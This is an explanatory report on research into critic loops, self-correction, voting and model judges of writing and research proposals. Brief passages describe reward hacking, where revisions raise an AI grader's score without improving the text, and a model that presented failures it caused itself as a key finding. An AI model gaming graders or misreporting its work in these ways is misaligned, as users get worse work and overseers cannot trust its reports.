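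Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same, so accuracy can rise even when most changed answers are wrong. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The failure rate shows that much of the revision was wasted, but the formula requires a separate figure for correct answers that became wrong.

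The paper reports that under 2% of all changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which doesn't fit its other figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and 34% of the new answers were right. If almost no right answers had been lost, accuracy should have risen by about 7 points. Instead it fell by 2, so about 9 points' worth of right answers must have been lost, which means more than 40% of the changes made a right answer wrong. Answers that the software could not read might explain part of this gap, but they made up less than 6% of the total.

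### A precise reviewer whose advice went unused

A critic can also be right without changing the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one system, a planner divided up the problem, a generator solved it and a reviewer sent comments back. In another, three equal agents discussed a shared draft that all of them had to approve.

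| System | Right at first submission | Right after retries | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Planner, generator and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Three agents sharing a draft | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The first column of results is the fairer measure of a critic loop because, before each retry, an evaluator with the reference answer told the system that its submission was wrong. Most real pipelines don't have that help.

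The specialist reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the equal agents. But its useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the shared-draft system. The generator received the reviewer's advice as a separate note and could acknowledge it while keeping its answer. This also protected it from false alarms, as it kept 92% of the right answers that the reviewer criticised, while the agents with the shared draft kept 71%.

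When the generator had to acknowledge each critique, useful criticism changed the answer less often, only 17.5% of the time, and accuracy after retries fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Placing the advice directly in the generator's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, but the generator acted on useful criticism less often (22.7%) than in the original system, so greater use of the advice can't explain the improvement. The shared-draft system also differed in its approval rule and used about 50% more tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its lead came from acting on criticism.

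### The dispute over self-correction

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains, but some of their loops used the answer key to decide when to stop. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated such experiments with and without the key.

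| Model and questions | First answer | Self-correction with the answer key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply on the multiple-choice common-sense questions because GPT-3.5, when prompted to look for problems in its answer, often switched to an option that was wrong but seemed relevant.

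Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains in a Self-Refine experiment where the model had to write text that included given concepts. The feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Rajasekaran's first website designs also improved as soon as the generator received the grading criteria.

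*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether models could find an error and whether they could fix one. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, and the researchers marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution. In one, the model left out "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

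When told which step was wrong, PaLM 2 continued from there and repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step repaired 5% to 22%. Finding the mistake was therefore a large part of the difficulty.

Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected 85% of the wrong answers but led to few repairs. The apparent conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding comes from a difference in what the studies measured. Tyen and colleagues required a model to name the exact step, while Tanveer counted any rejection of a wrong answer, even for an invented reason. A critic can correctly reject an answer without giving the generator any information that helps repair it.

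### Why an accurate generator has less to gain

The same critic can help one generator and harm another, depending on how many of the generator's answers are right to begin with. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, Tyen and colleagues' method corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At those rates, they calculated, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Accuracy would stay the same for a model that starts at about 87%. These figures are rough because the sample included only 45 right answers, three of which were spoiled.

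On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where the models had more correct answers to spoil, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

The rates in the formula also change with the generator and the task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both generators and critics and found that critics caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators, which also make fewer errors. However, critics recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems, which reduces false rejections where the generator is most accurate.

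Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, also do some of the critic's job. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they recovered from mistakes in their reasoning two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation. On a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often.

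### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

More recent models can sometimes correct themselves without outside help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on several kinds of task in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In one, the model had to set several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list held. Finding such a combination can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions in turn. The table compares this task with multiple-choice reasoning questions. All figures are percentages of the full set of questions.

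| Model | True-or-false puzzles: repaired | True-or-false puzzles: damaged | Multiple choice: repaired | Multiple choice: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On the puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and made almost no right ones wrong, because a right answer passes every check. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by half a point. Gemini 3 Pro could gain only 3 points on the puzzles, rising from 97% to 100%.

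Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check the answers in each part of a larger reasoning test. Self-correction helped more on the parts rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). This supports using self-review for tasks such as checking that a budget adds up, though the study didn't compare self-correction with using the same number of tokens for more attempts.

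### ReCrit: training a model to respond to criticism

Developers can also train the generator to tell when it should change its answer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, did this for science questions. The model answered, received a comment and answered again. The comments came from templates that opposed the answer, supported it or asked for another check, without saying anything about the science. The reward depended on both answers:

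| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

A reward based only on the second answer treats a corrected answer the same as one that was right both times. In tests with Qwen3.5-9B, training with this reward led the model to correct a wrong answer on 3.9% of questions and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 3.7%. With the full ReCrit system, those rates were 13.5% and 4.6%. Accuracy after criticism was 55.6% with ReCrit, compared with 45.4% for the untrained model. Part of the gain came from another trained model that chose the final answer. Without it, accuracy was 53.0%.

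The reward is higher for correcting a mistake than for being right both times, so the model could learn to give worse first answers. ReCrit limits this risk by applying the training mainly to the second answer. The 9-billion-parameter model's first answers did not get worse, but a smaller version's scored about a point lower on average.

The comments contained no scientific information, so the corrections must have come from the model's second pass at the question. The same result might be possible without a critic.

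### Comparing critics with more attempts

A critic loop uses several times as many tokens as a single answer, and a model given that many tokens can often do better without criticism. The standard comparison is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the software returns the most common answer.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. At least three of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time, so a majority vote gives 68% accuracy. A critic loop that uses as much compute as five attempts and reaches 65% is more accurate than a single attempt but less accurate than the vote. Voting helps less on questions where the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

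The experiments with outside reviewers used many more tokens than a single attempt. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, Tanveer's system used 3,511 tokens per problem, enough for about five unreviewed answers at 668 tokens each. Yang and colleagues' reviewer system used as many tokens as about 22 single attempts. Neither experiment included a vote among repeated attempts, so neither shows that review was the best use of the tokens.

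Huang and colleagues made an early comparison of debate and majority voting, using GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems. A debate that used nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) ran a more thorough test with small Qwen2.5 models on two sets of 150 mathematics problems. It counted every token a method generated, including critiques, and compared the method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. No method did significantly better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did significantly worse. All ten involved a model that judged or rewrote its own work.

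Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism used about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer. In five of the six combinations of model and problem set, it had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer. With the largest model (7 billion parameters), it scored 66.7% on competition problems, while a vote using the same number of tokens scored 73.0%.

The clearest test compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers. In one, the model read all eight and picked the one it judged best. In the other, the software returned the most common answer.

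| Model size (parameters) | School problems: model picks | School problems: most common | Competition problems: model picks | Competition problems: most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting did better each time, although the differences for the largest model could be due to chance. Judgement therefore seems to improve with model size, and these models are far weaker than current leading ones. Mirzaei's comparisons could also miss real differences smaller than about five points.

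A loop can look efficient because it rarely revises an answer. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried. *ATLAS* reports a similar result for a version of Self-Refine in which the critic decides when to stop. The critic accepted the first draft on most questions.

In tests with larger models, simpler methods also generally matched or beat more complex ones, though results differed on whether debate beats a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate, on questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, the single agent did as well or better unless it had too much trouble using the material in its context. In *Think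 More or Read More?* (2026), however, debate beat a single agent that had room for longer reasoning. But voting did at least as well as debate for the same number of generated tokens, and reading other agents' text did not reliably make an individual agent more accurate, so debate's advantage probably came from combining several answers.

Revision can be worth the tokens it uses if the system is good at deciding when to use it. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a system that revises an answer repeatedly and uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it scored 11.7 points higher than a vote among 20 answers while using almost the same number of tokens. On AIME problems, it came within a point of the vote with about 80% fewer tokens.

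The result can also depend on whether researchers count the tokens a verifier reads as well as those it writes. The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) checks the steps of a mathematical solution and either certifies the answer or declines to. It writes about as many tokens as eight new solutions would take, but including the tokens it reads brings the total closer to 19 solutions. Of the answers it certified, 87.6% were right, compared with 82.9% of the answers accepted only when eight independent attempts all agreed. That is a difference of fewer than two questions in 35.

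A developer can use more than one method. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examines how to divide a budget between writing new solutions and checking existing ones. It recommends that as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks on each. A vote works only when software can tell that two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Five drafts of the well proposal would all be different, so a vote couldn't pick the most common one.

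## Do critic loops improve writing and research?

A funding proposal has no answer key, so researchers can't count the errors that revision fixes and introduces, as they do for mathematics problems. Human readers take time to compare drafts and disagree with each other, so researchers usually have a language model score the text before and after revision.

A higher score may mean only that the draft has more of the features the scoring model rewards, which would be reward hacking. If the critic favors the same features, its advice can raise the score without improving the draft for its real readers. Suppose the critic of the well proposal recommends a heading above every paragraph, and the scoring model gives higher scores to drafts with headings. The score might rise from 70 to 78 while the foundation's reviewer finds the proposal no better. Reward hacking happened with the college essays,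 and it may account for some of the 79% gain in *Artificial Organisations*.

Better models may make this problem worse, though the evidence here is one user's impression rather than a measurement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

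### WritingPreferenceBench: do models share readers' tastes?

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of taste in writing. Twenty models wrote texts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious errors, and 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The final set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The two texts in a pair are similar in length, and at least two of three annotators preferred the same one.

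Fourteen general-purpose models then judged which text in each pair was better. On average they agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement ranged from 42.0%, for OpenAI's o3 on the Chinese pairs, to 68.7%, for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro on the English pairs. The o3 result is too far below 50% to be chance across 600 pairs, so o3 seems to have consistently applied criteria that differed from the annotators'.

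One small model, trained to write out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives this as the figure for all models of that type, but the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

Agreement with the annotators also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 80.0% of English poems and 34.8% of English scripts. On practical documents, a group that includes proposals, the 14 judges averaged about 62% agreement in English and 46% in Chinese.

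Suppose a loop keeps a revision whenever a judge prefers it, and the judge agrees with readers 54% of the time when the two versions differ only in style. The loop will then choose the version readers like less 46% of the time. Most first drafts also have plainer faults, such as a missing budget line. WritingPreferenceBench deliberately excludes these, so it doesn't measure how well judges catch them. Its judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

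### Larger critics and larger revisers

A critique also has to suit the model that will act on it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a writing benchmark with its own scoring model. They first replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and the reviser the same. Then they replaced the reviser while keeping the draft and the critique the same.

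Another model, gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique before seeing the revision, and then rated how closely the revision followed the critique. The table shows how each rating changed, on a ten-point scale. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| What grew | The other model | Quality of the critique | How closely the reviser followed it | Gain in the text's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8 to 32 | Qwen3-4B revises | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
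| Critic, 8 to 32 | Qwen3-8B revises | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic, 8 to 32 | Qwen3-32B revises | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic, 8 to 70 | Llama-3.2-3B revises | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic, 8 to 70 | Llama-3.1-8B revises | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Reviser, 4 to 32 | Qwen3-32B criticises | Same | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Reviser, 8 to 32 | Qwen3-32B criticises | Same | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Reviser, 3 to 70 | Llama-3.3-70B criticises | Same | +1.76 | +0.56 |
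| Reviser, 8 to 70 | Llama-3.3-70B criticises | Same | +1.09 | +0.32 |

The judge always rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but using a larger critic raised the text's score by only 0.09 points on average, compared with 0.39 for a larger reviser. Some of that 0.39 may not be due to the critique, because a larger model might have improved a small model's draft without one. The experiment did not include larger revisers without a critique.

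One pair of critiques shows how better advice can be less useful. Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. The smaller critic asked for a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and Qwen3-8B made most of them. The larger critic asked for a redesign that connected the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but Qwen3-8B added a few symbols and never connected the rival to the climax. Qwen3-8B scored 3.50 for following this critique and 8.75 for following the simpler one. Kim and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

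### TAISCORE: rewarding advice that the generator can use

Kim and colleagues then trained a critic with a reward called TAISCORE, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together and rates four things:

- whether the critique names a real and important weakness;
- whether the revision follows the critique;
- whether the revision improves on that particular point;
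- whether both stay faithful to the task.

It then gives a final mark from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

The researchers compared this with two simpler rewards. The first depended only on whether the revision was better than the draft. If the critic of the well proposal asked for a livelier opening, and the generator ignored this but corrected the budget, the critic would get full credit for the correction. The second depended only on the quality of the critique, so a critic could earn it with sensible advice that the generator was unable to carry out.

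In training, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft once with each. If rᵢ is the mark for critique i, the training signal is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four marks) / standard deviation of the four marks.

With marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8, the signals are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last critique more likely and the first less likely. Because the draft and the generator are the same for all four critiques, the critic gets no credit for an easy task or a capable generator.

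The researchers also trained the generator, using 2,000 pairs of drafts and revisions in which a judge that could not see the critique preferred the revision. This taught the generator to write first drafts that were more like its revisions. The researchers alternated between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds, so that the critic could adapt as the generator changed.

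### Where the rise from 72.33 to 76.72 came from

In the main result, Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 76.72 out of 100. For both scores, the generator wrote the text in one attempt with no critic present, so the gain measures how much it learned from critiques in training. The scores don't show how much a critic adds to a running pipeline.

| Critic used to prepare the generator's training data | Generator's score after training |
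|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, with no critic training | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for good critiques | 75.18 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, trained with TAISCORE | 75.96 |
| 8B critic, trained with TAISCORE in alternation with the generator | 76.72 |

An ordinary prompted critic was enough to gain 3.08 of the 4.39 points. TAISCORE added 0.55, and alternating the training added another 0.76. The comparison has no generator trained on revisions made without a critique, so some of the 3.08 points may not depend on having a critic.

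The critic worked best with the generator it had trained alongside. When Kim and colleagues paired Qwen3-8B with critics trained for two smaller generators, it scored 74.62 and 75.08, both below the 75.41 it scored with the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic. A critic trained for a different generator can therefore be worse than an untrained large model.

The method also helped with research reports. On DeepResearch-Gym, which checks reports against a list of key points, the share of points that Qwen3-8B's reports supported rose from 71.9% to 76.1%. The share they contradicted stayed close to 1%. The list gives the judge specific items to check, but it doesn't cover whether a report is well argued.

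### How much comes from simply revising again?

A second attempt can improve a text even if nobody has criticised it. Kim and colleagues measured this before training the generator. They gave Qwen3-8B the same drafts, which had an average score of 72.33, and changed only the feedback. In one condition, a generic critique asked for improvements in clarity, relevance and similar qualities without mentioning anything in the draft. In another, each draft came with a critique of a different text.

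| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| TAISCORE critic's comments on another text | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B's comments on this text | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| TAISCORE critic's comments on this text | 75.11 | 2.78 |

Revising again without a critique produced 35% of the gain achieved with the trained critic. The rest depended on the comments being about the text under revision, since the same critic's comments on a different text helped less than no comments.

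With the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic, a second attempt alone accounts for 65% of the gain (0.97 of 1.49 points). Most pipelines also use an untrained critic. A developer who compares only the first and final drafts would credit the critic with about three times what it added.

The trained generator's first drafts also scored higher (75.96) than the revisions in this live loop (75.11), so a developer who can train the generator may get the benefit without running a critic on every document.

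All these scores come from models. To check the reward, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. It chose the same top revision as gpt-oss-120B on 89.5% of tasks, where ties for first place counted as a match if the models' top choices overlapped at all. When both models had a clear preference between two revisions, they agreed 77.9% of the time. Two models can also agree because they share preferences that people don't have.

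The researchers therefore asked three university students to compare texts for 50 tasks without knowing which system had written each text. The table counts the majority's choice for each task. Two comparisons each had one task with no majority.

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISCORE against no training | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| TAISCORE against the gpt-oss-120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
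| Alternating training against TAISCORE alone | 36 | 8 | 5 |

This is good evidence that the training produced text people preferred. But the students compared only texts from trained generators and the original model, not the revisions made with no critique or with another text's critique. The estimate of how much of the improvement comes from revising again is therefore based on a model's scores.

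### HeurekaBench: a critic for scientific analysis

Research can be easier to score than an essay when a published study already has the answer. In *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) tested an agent called Biomni on 50 open-ended questions about data from individual cells, such as how signals between cells change in ageing muscle. The agent had to plan and run its own analysis. GPT-4o then broke each answer and the matching published finding into separate facts and scored how well they agreed from 1 to 5.

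One critic reviewed the agent's plan before the analysis began, and another reviewed the finished analysis and could ask for more work. The table groups the answers by their scores without a critic as strong (above 4), middling (between 2 and 4), or weak (the rest).

| Model and answers | Questions | No critic | Critic of the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, strong | 4 | 4.55 | 2.00 | 4.85 |
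| gpt-oss-120B, middling | 16 | 2.79 | 2.44 | 2.98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, weak | 30 | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, strong | 4 | 4.67 | 3.15 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, middling | 13 | 2.66 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, weak | 33 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.48 |

With Qwen3, the final critic seems to have helped weak answers and harmed good ones, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. The researchers grouped the questions by their scores in one run and compared them with another run. Because the agent's work varies from run to run, unusually low or high scores in one run would tend to be followed by scores closer to the middle in another, even without a critic. The strong group also has only four questions.

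The averages over all 50 questions, taken from three runs, avoid this problem. The final critic raised gpt-oss-120B's average from 2.08 to 2.40 but lowered Qwen3's from 1.85 to 1.73. The improvement of up to 22% in the paper's abstract matches the rise in a single run (2.04 to 2.49), but the rise over three runs was 15%. No test had the agent continue working without a critique, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critic's advice from that of the extra work.

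In HeurekaBench, the critic that reviewed the plan lowered both averages, to 1.92 and 1.56. By contrast, Google reported that Jules's planning critic reduced coding failures. The HeurekaBench critic had to judge the plan before any analysis of the data, and changing a sound plan could spoil every later step.

GPT-4o's scores are more trustworthy here than a model's scores for an essay. Panigrahi and colleagues had 11 biologists score 25 of the answers, and GPT-4o came within a point of their most common score on 23 of them. The biologists and GPT-4o could both compare the answers with the published finding, which a critic of new research doesn't have.

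### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research that nobody has done yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that a researcher scored higher.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to 50%, though with so few pairs each figure could be off by about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strength at other work doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

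The researchers found the task hard too. Before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then let them discuss their disagreements in pairs. Agreement was 77% after the discussions, but only when counting fairly clear cases, in which the researchers felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

They also had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model could agree with a hurried researcher and still be wrong about which project would succeed.

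Two of the models' weaknesses matter for a critic. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a pipeline that compares drafts should show them in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A critic choosing between versions of the well proposal faces this second kind of choice, because every version answers the same brief. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer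 could try hiding the brief for one of the comparisons.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on the choices an agent makes during long tasks. They averaged 51% on each of the two kinds of research choice, and 58% and 36% on the two kinds of engineering choice. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers published in 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. A critic that responds mainly to presentation would therefore approve them too easily.

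### Models' judgement of their own research

Loops in which one model fills both roles are also limited by that model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group, graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of employees, though models may do better or worse on other organisations' tasks.

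An earlier round of the same project shows the kind of mistake a research critic needs to catch. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic could see the cause in the records of the failed runs, but might find the result striking if it read only the write-up.

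Some research results can also be tested directly, unlike the quality of an essay. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a method for training models, then measured how much the method improved a model. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published. That figure doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

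### Testing a critic with human readers

Few studies from 2026 have people compare text from a critic loop with text written without one. The student comparisons in Kim and colleagues' study come closest, but they tested the effect of training. The biologists in HeurekaBench checked the scoring model, not the critic, and the researchers in TASTE judged proposals that had not been through a loop.

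The charity could run a small version of the missing experiment. The generator would revise each of 50 old funding proposals twice, once with the critic's comments and once with only a request to improve the text. People who have awarded grants would then choose between the two revisions without knowing which was which. If there were no ties, the version revised with the critic's comments would have to be chosen in at least 33 of the 50 comparisons for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

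A critic that helps only a little would often fail this test. If readers prefer its version 60% of the time, the charity would need about 200 proposals for a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per comparison, that is about 33 hours of reading.
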